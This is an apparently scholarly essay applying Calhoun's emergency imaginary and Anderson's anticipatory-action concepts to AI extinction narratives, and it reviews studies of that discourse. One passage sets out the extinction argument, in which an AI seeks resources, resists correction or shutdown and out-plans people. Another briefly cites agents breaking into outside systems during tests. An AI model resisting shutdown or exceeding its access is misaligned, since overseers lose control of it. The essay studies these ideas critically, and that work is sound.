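# Emergency and Catastrophic Imaginaries in the Study of AI Extinction Narratives

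## Calhoun's idea of the emergency imaginary

An AI extinction narrative is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans, told to explain or motivate action now. On 30 May 2023, prominent AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement of the concern behind such accounts. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they held that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center, noted that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. He thought it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI risks would not "catch us off guard".

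The sentence gives no date or mechanism, and it leaves open what anyone should do. Readers have to supply the rest, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helps them because they already know how to picture those. Sociologists and geographers study shared pictures of this kind and ask what governments and other organisations do because of them. In *A World of Emergencies* (2004), written long before AI extinction was a political topic, the American sociologist Craig Calhoun drew on famines and civil wars to explain what changes when people treat a danger as an emergency. He called this way of seeing the "emergency imaginary". His account does not settle whether any particular danger is real.

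### Social and sociotechnical imaginaries

Calhoun took the word "imaginary" from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A social imaginary is a shared, mostly unstated way of picturing the social world that shapes what people see and do. In *On Social Imaginary*, Taylor distinguishes it from a theory of society, which may belong to only a few specialists. Large groups share an imaginary and carry it in images, stories and legends. It makes common practices possible and gives people a shared sense that those practices are legitimate.

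Taylor's example is a general election. To vote, a person has to understand that other citizens are choosing separately among the same alternatives, that the choices add up to one binding decision, and that bribery or threats would spoil it. Few voters could state all this as doctrine. Taylor compares their knowledge to the ability to get around a familiar place without a map. Theories can still become part of the imaginary over time. Grotius's and Locke's ideas about natural rights began with a handful of seventeenth-century thinkers, spread among elites and then through whole societies, and now seem too obvious to mention.

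Scholars of science and technology use a related term, "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined in 2009, drawing partly on Taylor. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, quotes Jasanoff's later definition of these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim first applied the term to nuclear power, in *Containing the Atom* (2009). They found that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", while South Korea pursued "atoms for development". The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

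Sociotechnical and emergency imaginaries overlap a little. CASTAC's *Anthropology, STS, and the Politics of Imagination in Navigating Socio-Environmental Change* (2024), a post on an anthropology blog, quotes a passage in which Jasanoff also allows for visions "of resistance against the undesirable", and American "containment" was already partly a vision of danger. But the emphasis differs. A sociotechnical imaginary concerns a future that people want and are building. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* does not apply the term to an individual's vision until others share it and people start working to realise it. The emergency imaginary concerns an interruption, and those who share it mostly want things to go back to how they were.

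### How people picture an emergency

Calhoun wrote about humanitarian aid. At the time, 23 of the 25 entries on one list of pressing humanitarian emergencies involved armed conflict. Television news called them all emergencies, and governments, United Nations agencies and charities spent tens of billions of dollars a year responding. Calhoun asked why "emergency" had become the standard word and what it distorted.

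Calhoun argues that the idea of "emergency" now works like "nation" or "market". People use it to make sense of events, then organise budgets, laws and careers around it, so the idea helps to form the world it describes. When people see an event as an emergency, they stress its "apparent unpredictability, abnormality and brevity" and conclude that somebody has to respond. They assume that the global system normally runs smoothly. When something occasionally goes wrong, as when plaque in an artery causes a stroke or pressure builds up in a boiler room, they expect quick action to put it right.

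An emergency in this sense differs slightly from a crisis. The word "crisis" suggests a decisive turning point, after which matters go one way or another, so announcing one invites the question of what comes afterwards. An emergency is as urgent, but the idea doesn't imply that the situation is about to resolve itself, and someone who announces one is mostly asking for immediate help.

The emergency imaginary is also fairly recent. Calhoun's 2010 chapter *The Idea of Emergency* compares the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 with the Asian tsunami of 2004. Only the tsunami was an emergency in the modern sense, and the scale of suffering does not explain the difference. Many people in 1755 took the earthquake for an act of God. Some aid came from England, but it took weeks or months to arrive and went largely to reconstruction. People feel they must act partly because they believe they can, and by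 2004 there were global relief organisations, nearly instant pictures, a body of international law and a habit of concern for distant strangers.

The 2010 chapter improves the definition by calling emergencies "brief, or at least very urgent", since some of the earlier examples had lasted for decades. Calhoun also sorts the features of the imaginary into two clusters. One describes the event: sudden, unpredictable, urgent, and an exception to normal order. The other describes the humanitarian response: neutrality, an equal claim to care for every individual, and a duty that rests on common humanity alone. The features of the event also apply well outside aid work. Calhoun finds them in how central bankers see a sudden loss of liquidity in the mortgage market and how states see a "rogue" government's moves towards nuclear weapons, though neither case requires neutrality.

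### Three distortions

Treating crises as emergencies makes the results of human action look like things that merely happened. Calhoun cites Red Cross figures for 1991 to 2000: at least 665,598 deaths from natural disasters, 86,923 from technological ones, and more than 2.3 million from conflict. Conflict, the largest category, is the most plainly caused by people, and even the "natural" deaths depend on who lives on flood plains and who farms exhausted soil. In Darfur, in western Sudan, agencies and journalists spoke of hatred between "Arabs" and "Black Africans", as if the killing had started by itself. In Calhoun's account, the government had set the militias in motion and armed many of them because it feared political opposition, and it benefited when the violence was described as an eruption it could not have predicted.

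Slow developments also come to look sudden. The Ethiopian famine of 1984–85 shocked television audiences, yet it came at the end of a drought cycle that dated back to the 1960s, under a government that had been squeezing the countryside for years. Aid agencies still described the displacement of Palestinians as an emergency after more than sixty years. Calhoun (2010) adds that somebody has nearly always given warning, such as a financial analyst decried as a pessimist, an official called alarmist, or a United Nations observer dismissed as a do-gooder. He argues that whether or not people heed the warning, it hardly changes the general sense that the event came from nowhere. He is persuasive about how events still surprise people after warnings, but less so about how predictable the events were, because he does not count the famines and crashes that some observers must also have predicted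 but that never came.

The last distortion concerns place. People look for the causes of an emergency in Rwanda or Bosnia within the country itself, usually in ancient ethnic hatred. Calhoun points to causes that lay elsewhere: a collapse in the world price of coffee before the Rwandan genocide, heavy foreign debt in Yugoslavia's last years, and in Sudan the discovery of oil that goes mainly to rich countries. People also describe emergencies as though they had no particular viewpoint, when the events look like emergencies from the wealthy countries that send aid. United Nations researchers wrote of "a wave of emergencies" in the 1990s, which suggests a surge from outside the global system, but Calhoun thinks the conflicts grew as that system spread and tightened.

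### Management, charity and the normal world

The emergency imaginary leads to two kinds of response, both of which Calhoun considers depoliticizing. Managers treat an emergency as a fault in a system, which they try to contain and repair without opening the system itself to democratic decision. Humanitarians try to relieve suffering regardless of who the sufferers are or what they have done. This impartiality is the source of their moral authority, but it can be agonising in practice. Doctors in Rwanda, for example, worried that they were treating killers who would go back to killing. Both managers and humanitarians leave it to others to ask who created the conditions that made the emergency possible.

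People caught in an emergency also lose standing. Humanitarian appeals rest on a strong sense that human beings can act together to stop suffering, but Calhoun observes that they assign this power to the helpers. They present the sufferers as victims, preferably women and children, and the help as a gift, so nobody needs to ask whether the givers had a more specific responsibility. In the 2010 chapter, Calhoun counters this image by pointing out that neighbours, relatives and friends on the spot provide most of the care in emergencies, though foreign experts are usually the only ones audiences hear.

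When citizens of rich countries class the world's conflicts as exceptions, they tacitly reassure themselves that the systems they depend on work and will keep working. Calhoun calls the emergency imaginary a mirror in which they affirm their own "shaky normality". He thinks this comfort is incomplete, because the same stream of exceptions also feeds a vague fear.

Calhoun later contrasted this argument with a better-known theory of emergency power. The jurist Carl Schmitt treated the capacity to declare a state of exception as part of sovereignty, and the philosopher Giorgio Agamben asked whether people now live permanently under such exceptions. Both focus on the ruler's declaration. For Calhoun, that leaves out how an emergency comes to seem to require action at all, and which actions seem necessary. When people imagine an event as an emergency, it seems fitting to respond to it or to prepare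 by building capacity to limit its effects after it begins, but not to change the order that produced it. This is probably his most widely applicable claim, because it concerns the choice among remedies and does not depend on the danger being exaggerated.

### AIDS and Sudan

Calhoun treats AIDS more carefully than his other examples, and it suits his argument because the danger was undeniably real. President George W. Bush used the word "emergency" in his 2003 State of the Union address, when he promised more American action in Africa. According to United Nations figures for 2002, 28 million of the world's 40 million HIV-positive people lived on that continent. Calhoun agrees that this was an emergency in some sense, but he objects to imagining it only as one.

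Calhoun describes how the disease affected ordinary life. Sick people lived for years and needed care, and women gave most of it, leaving school or paid work. Infection was rising faster among women than men, so a new inequality between the sexes was forming. There were some 14 million orphans. Farming suffered because there were too few workers and because parents died before they could pass on what they knew. A plan built around the emergency would provide short-term prevention and drugs, but it would do little about these other effects, which amounted to a lasting change in how some societies worked.

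The AIDS example shows what a short time-frame leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the frame caused the neglect, since Calhoun does not compare countries or agencies that described AIDS differently. He also remarks that for all the talk of an AIDS emergency there had been "precious little action", which suggests that calling AIDS an emergency did not guarantee even an urgent response.

Relief may also prolong an emergency, as Sudan illustrates. The country had been at civil war for all but 11 of its nearly 50 years of independence, and foreign aid came to rival the estimated $500 million a year that the government earned from oil. Calhoun cites Randolph Martin, who called the aid organisations "unwitting accomplices" because their care for the victims allowed both the government and the rebels to ignore them, which reduced the pressure to end the war. Calhoun himself says only that aid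 may have this effect. He is more confident about the 1980s, when he worked in Khartoum on a system to track donors. Aid went overwhelmingly to emergency relief at the expense of longer-term development, the donors quarrelled over who had the right to deliver it where, and the aid-dependent government found it harder and harder to function.

### The limits of the argument

Calhoun writes that the emergencies are "real and devastating" and demand urgent attention. He does not regard them as tricks for frightening or mobilising the public, though he suspects that the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terror alerts were something of the kind. He also thinks relief should not be abandoned in order to work on root causes, since most root causes have no ready solution and saving a life is good in itself. In another essay, *The Imperative to Reduce Suffering*, he defends aid workers'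 scepticism about master plans to end conflict and poverty, and warns that managers are under an illusion when they believe every emergency can be managed.

Calhoun's practical advice is to stop treating emergencies as exceptions. He draws on Charles Perrow, who studied technological disasters and argued that accidents are "normal" in certain complex systems, where something will fail but no one can predict which part. Designers who expect failures and build in ways to cope with them often do better than those who aim for a system without accidents. Calhoun wants famines and wars to be approached the same way, along with efforts to make them rarer. This advice is in some tension with his later remark that preparedness leaves the existing order in place. The two are compatible only if planners also keep working on the causes of emergencies, and he gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

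Most of Calhoun's cases had begun before the outside world responded, with refugees already fleeing and cameras filming them. He describes the American invasion of Iraq as part of a project of managing emergencies "actual and threatened", but says little about how a merely threatened emergency comes to justify action. The geographer Ben Anderson took up that problem in 2010 under the term "anticipatory action". The problem matters for AI because the extinction described in warnings has not happened, whether or not those warnings share the features on Calhoun's list.

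## How imagined futures justify action: Anderson's account

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), Anderson points out that governments drop bombs, cull birds and set up carbon markets because of something that "has not and may never happen". Anderson finds it puzzling that a future that doesn't exist can both cause an action and justify it. Such action is also hard to judge afterwards, because if it succeeds, the disaster never comes, and critics can say it was never going to happen.

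Anderson asks how people make an absent event real enough to act on, and how their actions affect other people. He does not conclude that acting on the future is irrational.

### Catastrophe and emergency

Anderson finds three traits in how governments see terrorism, epidemics that cross between species, and climate change. Each danger is potentially catastrophic, since it could irreversibly alter the conditions of life. Its source is hard to discern, because terrorists blend into the population and a flu virus may mutate wherever people and birds mingle. The disaster also seems to be incubating already, so officials search for early warnings such as signs of "radicalisation". Because stopping one plot or outbreak leaves the conditions for the next in place, Anderson concludes that anticipatory action has to become a permanent part of government.

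This differs from Calhoun's brief emergency, because people can't go back to normal after an irreversible change. Calhoun criticised people for overlooking how emergencies grow out of the global system, whereas the planners Anderson describes already assume that disasters grow out of air travel, intensive farming and flows of money. They still want to protect these parts of the existing order, because liberal economies depend on movement and risk-taking.

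Scholars use "catastrophic imaginary" loosely for a shared picture of a disaster that would irreversibly change the conditions of life. No single author defined it, but Aradau and Van Munster (2011), in *Politics of Catastrophe*, come close to a full account. They treat catastrophe as a way of governing future events that are unpredictable and may strike without warning. A reviewer in Society and Space explains that they chose the word partly for its root sense of "overturning" and partly because it marks the limit of expert knowledge and management. Because officials lack reliable frequencies for such events, they reason about what is possible instead of what is probable, and piece together explanations from details that look insignificant. They use imagination partly in place of evidence, and the US Department of Homeland Security even enlisted science fiction writers. The reviewer complains,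 with some reason, that the book leaves readers to judge the ethics of these practices.

In *Emergency Futures* (2017), Anderson contrasts catastrophe with emergency more sharply. He writes that people who declare an emergency believe they still have time to make a difference, a faith that is absent in catastrophe. He cites Aradau and van Munster's observation that there are emergency planners, but "catastrophe planner" is not a profession. This seems to conflict with the 2010 article, in which potential catastrophes prompt an enormous amount of activity. The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish a catastrophe that has already happened from one that is still ahead. An irreversible disaster need not be inevitable, and people who think they can still prevent it may treat its prevention as an emergency.

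### Making a future present

Anderson divides anticipatory action into styles, practices and logics. A style is a set of general statements about how the future relates to the past and present. Believers in progress expect an open future that people can perfect, and some religious believers expect an appointed End of the World. The planners in Anderson's study expect surprises. Older styles relied on good judgement or on statistics about past events, but neither is enough if the future may differ radically from anything on record. So planners imagine many possible futures, including improbable ones, and stay ready to add more. Anderson calls this "premediation", a term he takes from the media scholar Richard Grusin. He notes that a style tends to confirm itself. For someone who expects surprises, for example, a failed forecast is a reason to imagine more futures.

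Practices give a particular future its content. Anderson describes three: calculation, imagination and performance.

Anderson's example of calculation is a model by Risk Management Solutions, a company that estimates disaster losses for insurers. The model generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when the outbreak starts, how it develops, and what countermeasures people take. Users can then estimate losses across the whole set, combining the immediate loss of productivity and the long-term loss of life. They can also rank the features of a virus by how much each affects its spread. The model is new in that it recombines known elements into pandemics that have never occurred. But those elements come from virology and records of past epidemics, so the break with older statistical reasoning is less complete than Anderson's account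 of styles suggests.

Imagination works through pictures and stories. In 2006 the British government's Foresight directorate published four scenarios about infrastructure in a changed climate. One, "Tribal Trading", begins after a series of extreme climatic events and describes empty cities and clustered rural communities. Each scenario included an artist's impression, a timeline from 2005 to 2055 and short stories about people living in that world. Foresight warned readers not to treat any one scenario as a prediction. It then spent a year presenting the scenarios, partly in workshops with retail and logistics businesses.

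### Dark Winter

Anderson's example of performance, in which people act out a future event, is Dark Winter, an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington on 22–23 June 2001. It simulated a smallpox attack on shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, four organisations ran it, including a Washington think tank and a Johns Hopkins biodefence centre. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Journalists from NBC, CBS, the BBC and the *New York Times* questioned Nunn at a mock press conference.

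In the Dark Winter exercise, as O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) describe it in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, twelve people who held or had held high office played the National Security Council in three meetings covering two simulated weeks. The players set strategy, and the controllers fed their decisions back into the scenario where possible. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), by the end the imaginary epidemic had reached 16,000 people in 25 American states and spread to 15 other countries, while the players "watched helplessly".

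The designers meant the exercise to shock influential people in Washington, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. The magazine describes a long table lit like a Broadway stage, with observers in the dark around it and television reports interrupting the discussion. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 280 million people. The magazine quotes Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, as saying that the exercise "succeeded magnificently."

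A month later, Nunn told a House hearing that the exercise was only a test, "but Mr. Chairman, our lack of preparation is a real emergency". On 25 October 2001, during the anthrax attacks, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee heard evidence on the scenario from Nunn, O'Toole and two other organisers. The U.S. Senate's record, *Senate Hearing 107-431*, shows that the senator who opened the public session called a presentation of the exercise "riveting and instructive".

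Anderson follows the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff in finding that Dark Winter had two effects. It gave its players an experience of the country's weaknesses that they could testify about, and it brought new attention and urgency to bioterrorism. Lakoff recounts in *Unprepared* that a group of advocates had already been arguing since the mid-1990s that the United States was dangerously exposed to biological attack. The exercise gave them a vivid way to make that case.

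It is harder to say how much the exercise changed policy. Pitt Med reports that O'Toole and others briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001 and that the government ordered new vaccine within the week. But the September 11 attacks had just happened, and the government already had a contract for 40 million new doses. The exercise probably influenced what frightened officials did next, and it would have had less effect without the attacks.

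The scenario's designers based much of their epidemiology on the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), an article in medical anthropology, objects that they ignored the social conditions of that outbreak, which mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians. The players learned how fast the virus might spread and how little vaccine there was, but not why some people had been more exposed than others.

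### Precaution, preemption and preparedness

Once people have a future in view, they still have to decide what kind of action it calls for. Anderson calls the main ways of justifying and guiding that action "logics", and compares three:

| Logic | When it intervenes | The future it faces | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | After people identify a threat, before its damage becomes irreversible | A named possible future, even if the science is uncertain | Halts or limits a process from outside |
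| Preemption | Before a threat takes definite form | A potential event of low probability and high impact | Changes the situation in which the threat could arise |
| Preparedness | While the effects of an event are spreading | A generic "as if" event | Uses capacity built up beforehand to limit the effects |

Precaution comes from European environmental law of the 1970s, and the precautionary principle has more than 14 definitions. Anderson's main example is cutting greenhouse gas emissions. People know that climate change is already under way, but they are unsure how much warming will follow or what it will cost. They therefore have to keep asking whether a measure is proportionate to what the threat could become.

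Anderson uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as his example of preemption. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 had announced action against "emerging threats before they are fully formed". In his view, preemption differs from precaution because it sets off new events. The war produced new enemies and threats, and it also opened lucrative markets for private contractors. Anderson declines to call these effects failures because, under the logic of preemption, inaction is impossible and the other effects of acting don't matter. This is one of his weaker claims, since the officials who planned the war promised particular results and it seems fair to judge them by those.

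The distinction between precaution and preemption is also less clear than the table suggests. Anderson classes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as preemptive, though he concedes that it comes after the threat has emerged. It must therefore count as preemptive because it starts something new, whatever its timing. He offers the categories as aids to research and expects the response to a single danger to combine several of them.

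Preparedness means planning to cope with an event rather than trying to prevent it. Britain passed the Civil Contingencies Act in 2004 after a series of disruptions, including fuel protests and foot-and-mouth disease, and planners built up general capacities for coping with the next one. British cities now have designated rest centres and evacuation points, as well as anonymous industrial units with back-up communications for businesses. Here Anderson relies on the anthropologists Lakoff and Stephen Collier, who studied how governments came to protect the systems that daily life depends on. In *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, Lakoff (2008) traces how American health and security officials came, over three decades, to see infectious disease as a problem of preparedness at least as much as of prevention.

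Preparedness can overlook the causes of a threat, a problem that recalls Calhoun's complaint about emergencies. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) summarises later research by Aradau and van Munster on counter-terrorism exercises. They found that thinking about the future was often reduced to controlling entrances, exits and crowds, which drew attention away from why an attack might happen.

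### Which lives, and who decides

Anderson warns against "facile denunciation" of any action taken on behalf of the future. He also rejects the idea that such action always closes off the future, since the planners themselves assume that it will stay open. He asks instead which lives an action protects, who protects them, and with what effects, and then asks the same about the lives it abandons or destroys. Carbon offsets, for instance, let firms in rich countries compensate for their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere, usually in poorer countries. Anderson argues that offsets protect both the climate and a way of life built on continual economic growth, an argument one can accept while still thinking that the climate needs protecting.

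Other scholars have judged preemption more severely. In *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, Stockdale (2016) argues that the structure of preemption strains liberal democracy. Officials who must act before a crime happens have no crime to investigate, so they rely on an imagined one. The people who decide whether to act therefore also supply much of the evidence. Suspects can't disprove an accusation about something they have not yet done, and the usual legal protections weaken.

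Stockdale's first case is Mohamed Hersi, whom Canadian police arrested at Toronto airport in 2011. They alleged he was going to train with the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but admitted he posed no direct threat to Canadians at the time. He received ten years in prison. The second case is Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda operative whom the United States killed with a drone in Yemen the same year. The Justice Department had argued in a memo that deliberation within the executive branch alone could satisfy his right to due process.

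Al-Awlaki's case is a much stronger example than Hersi's, because Hersi had a trial and, as Stockdale acknowledges, liberal legal systems have long punished people for preparing serious crimes. Stockdale also grants that some would call al-Awlaki an enemy combatant, and that preemption may sometimes be legitimate. His argument applies much less to the other two logics, because a government can limit emissions or stockpile vaccine without naming a suspect.

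### Urgency, hope and boredom

Anderson's later work is about how these futures feel. In *Emergency Futures* he argues that a claim of emergency opens an interval, a short time when action can still prevent harm, and so makes delay a risk. He cites the critic Elaine Scarry, who argues that claims of emergency rely on an unspoken assumption that people can either think or act, which makes debate look like an obstacle. Claims of emergency also involve hope, because people don't demand urgent action against something they regard as fated.

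This hope can serve different ends. In August 2015, a year after a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, St Louis County declared a state of emergency in response to protests there, wanting a return to normal. Patrisse Cullors, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, had also spoken of a "state of emergency", but she meant the normal conditions of Black life in America. On the day of the county's declaration, people used the hashtag #whichemergency more than 10,000 times, many of them to name underfunded schools or heavy policing as the real emergency. These activists used the word to demand change to the existing order, so the conservative effect that Calhoun described is a tendency that depends on who is speaking.

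Anderson remarked in 2010 that making a future present does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Mid Sweden University's *Ben Anderson*, a summary of one of his talks, mentions a live pandemic exercise in which something like boredom spread among the participants. In *Boredom and the politics of climate change*, Anderson (2023) distinguishes boredom from denial and delay. Deniers care intensely, but they fear climate policy. People who favour delay accept that the climate is changing and weigh it against jobs or growth. Bored people turn to something else for a while but still face the demand to act when they come back, a condition Anderson calls "suspension". He is openly speculating, and repeatedly adds "if it exists".

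Boredom may be indifference or a defence against something overwhelming. Campaigners usually respond to it with more gripping stories. Anderson thinks such stories are necessary but is wary of expecting too much from "proper" feeling. He suggests that people might also use their boredom, for instance by getting bored with greenwashing.

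## What studies of AI extinction narratives have found

Scholars of AI extinction narratives have mostly used concepts related to Calhoun's and Anderson's rather than the originals. Some use the sociotechnical imaginary, although Jasanoff and Kim devised it for futures that people want. Others study hype or the language of national security. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares stories about AI with religious accounts of the apocalypse, in which upheaval comes before paradise. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces bold predictions to early AI research and blames them partly on vague theory and partly on opportunism.

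These scholars study how people tell stories about AI extinction and who gains from those stories. Some then conclude that the danger is implausible or that talking about it distracts from present harms, but those conclusions need separate evidence.

### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what researchers assume when they write about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts, kept 110 papers for closer study and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the final 81 papers.

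Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. These papers cite the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or victories at chess and Go, and treat AI as a rival that will eventually win. A considerable share also tie the loss of control to consciousness or sentience. One stipulates that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that these papers tend to assume machine awareness without explaining how better performance would produce it.

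The objection is fair to those papers, but the best-known argument for extinction risk does not depend on AI being conscious. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs it in five steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it achieve that goal. A system that could improve its own abilities might quickly overtake humans. It would then resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Those attempts would probably fail because the system could out-plan them.

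Bareis and colleagues also found many probability estimates, an example of the practice of calculation that Anderson described. One author gave a 5 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive within a few years. Two others speculated that progress in language-model agents could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. The reviewers think such figures make authors look like experts and give the impression that somebody must act. They are right that the figures are falsely precise, but a government can't avoid judging a risk by refusing to estimate it, because ignoring the risk in effect treats it as small.

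Several authors expect AGI to arrive suddenly. One describes a possible "momentary flash" between systems weaker than humans and systems far stronger. This suggests that there would be only a brief period for action, similar to the interval in Anderson's account of emergencies. Calhoun's account also includes suddenness. Other authors in the sample doubt that anyone can predict the timing.

Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, electricity, investment, ownership or politics on which AI development depends. Among the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that growth in AI would run into resource limits and the laws of physics, and Leggett compared uncontrollable AI with a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit. When papers leave these conditions out, AI looks like an agent that develops by itself. This is the review's most useful finding, because anyone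 who wants to slow or steer AI has to know who is building it and with what resources.

The summary table describes results as found in "many papers" or "few papers" but gives no counts. Much of the debate happens in blogs, books and commentaries, which the databases leave out, and the paper acknowledges that critical scholars also seem to publish elsewhere. The sample predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, including the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, so some of what was speculation in 2024 can now be observed.

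### Three manifestos and an off switch

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who warn of extinction. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A statement of research philosophy (2022) by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance.

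The comparison covers the future each camp imagines, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much power it thinks people have to change course. The camps differ sharply on the first three. MIRI's authors fear a system that would disempower everyone, including its makers. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem. DAIR's researchers want affected communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it. Bareis and colleagues seem mistaken to count Andreessen among the people whose political ties moved the extinction agenda to the centre of American policy, because he treats such fears as harmful in his manifesto.

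Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three texts deterministic on the fourth dimension, and they call MIRI's "explicitly fatalistic". Yet they also report that MIRI asks for a global "off switch" for AI development and sees a narrow window in which governments can still act, which is inconsistent with fatalism. MIRI predicts disaster if development continues as it is, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless people organise against it. Both claims are conditional, and a warning that harm will follow unless people act is not deterministic. It is still defensible to say that each camp presents its own remedy as nearly the only one, though one text per camp cannot show how common that habit is.

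Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in policy. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order triggered regulation at 10²⁶ computing operations, as if more computing reliably meant more danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach officials. They would rather have governments monitor AI continuously and judge policies by observable outcomes. This approach suits harms that people can notice and correct, but it helps less with extinction, which would leave nobody to observe the outcome, unless the monitors know which earlier signs to look for.

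### AI as a security matter

Political scientists use "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Someone with authority presents it as an existential threat to something people value, such as the state, and asks them to accept measures outside ordinary politics. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that successful securitization shows only that the portrayal was persuasive, not that the danger exists.

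One study analysed 25 public statements about AI in the United States, from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. Some speakers use threat-based language, naming an adversary and justifying exceptional measures such as secrecy. Others use risk-based language, describing conditions that could lead to harm and calling for precautions, monitoring and regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. Militarisation accounted for 10.67 per cent of the coded passages in that report and 1.60 per cent in Biden's executive order. Regulation accounted for 3.34 and 20.32 per cent respectively.

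Most of the technical organisations presented AI as a danger to all of humanity, a process called "macrosecuritization". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. This classification is doubtful by their own criteria, since the statement names no adversary, requests no exceptional measure and uses "risk" or "risks" twice.

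The choice of language matters because fear of a rival can make AI more dangerous. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government attacking another country's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. New Humanist's *he who fights monsters and ai* warns that frightened democracies may also use emergency powers and suspend freedoms at home.

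A country acting on fears for its own security can also make others safer. The United States ended its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the risk of biological attack fell worldwide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer steady risk management and note that many proposed AI rules, such as a duty to report test results, are routine in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Warnings of extinction can therefore lead to ordinary regulation as well as the exceptional response Calhoun associated with emergencies.

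### Hype and corporate authority

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes AGI as a case of "deep hype", meaning promises of civilisational change placed so vaguely in the future that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting money because the date and definition of AGI keep shifting. Belsunces Gonçalves counts extinction warnings as part of the hype, since they make the technology seem powerful and let its builders pose as ethical guardians.

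This explains a lot about how company heads can profit from warnings, but less about the technology. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction because it is not technically feasible, but acknowledges elsewhere in the article that researchers disagree about this.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and found four shared moves. Each writer denies being a prophet while making prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in history, concedes some risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his firm is indispensable without presenting it as a business. Because the firms compete and have different attitudes to risk, Barkett attributes the similarity partly to the position they share, but grants that imitation or market pressure may also explain it. Barkett did not examine whether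 the forecasts are accurate or whether readers believed them, though the point about who gets to define the future would hold even if both essays turned out to be right.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Belsunces Gonçalves describes extinction risks as "wishful worries", as do Bareis and colleagues. D. C. Brock coined the phrase for problems "that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the real troubles of the present. Calling a danger a wishful worry implies both that it is implausible and that talking about it draws attention away from something else. But one real danger can distract people from another, so showing that talk of extinction is a distraction would not show that extinction is implausible.

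In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue that a focus on extinction may keep society from addressing the harm that AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues divide this claim into four supposed effects of talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

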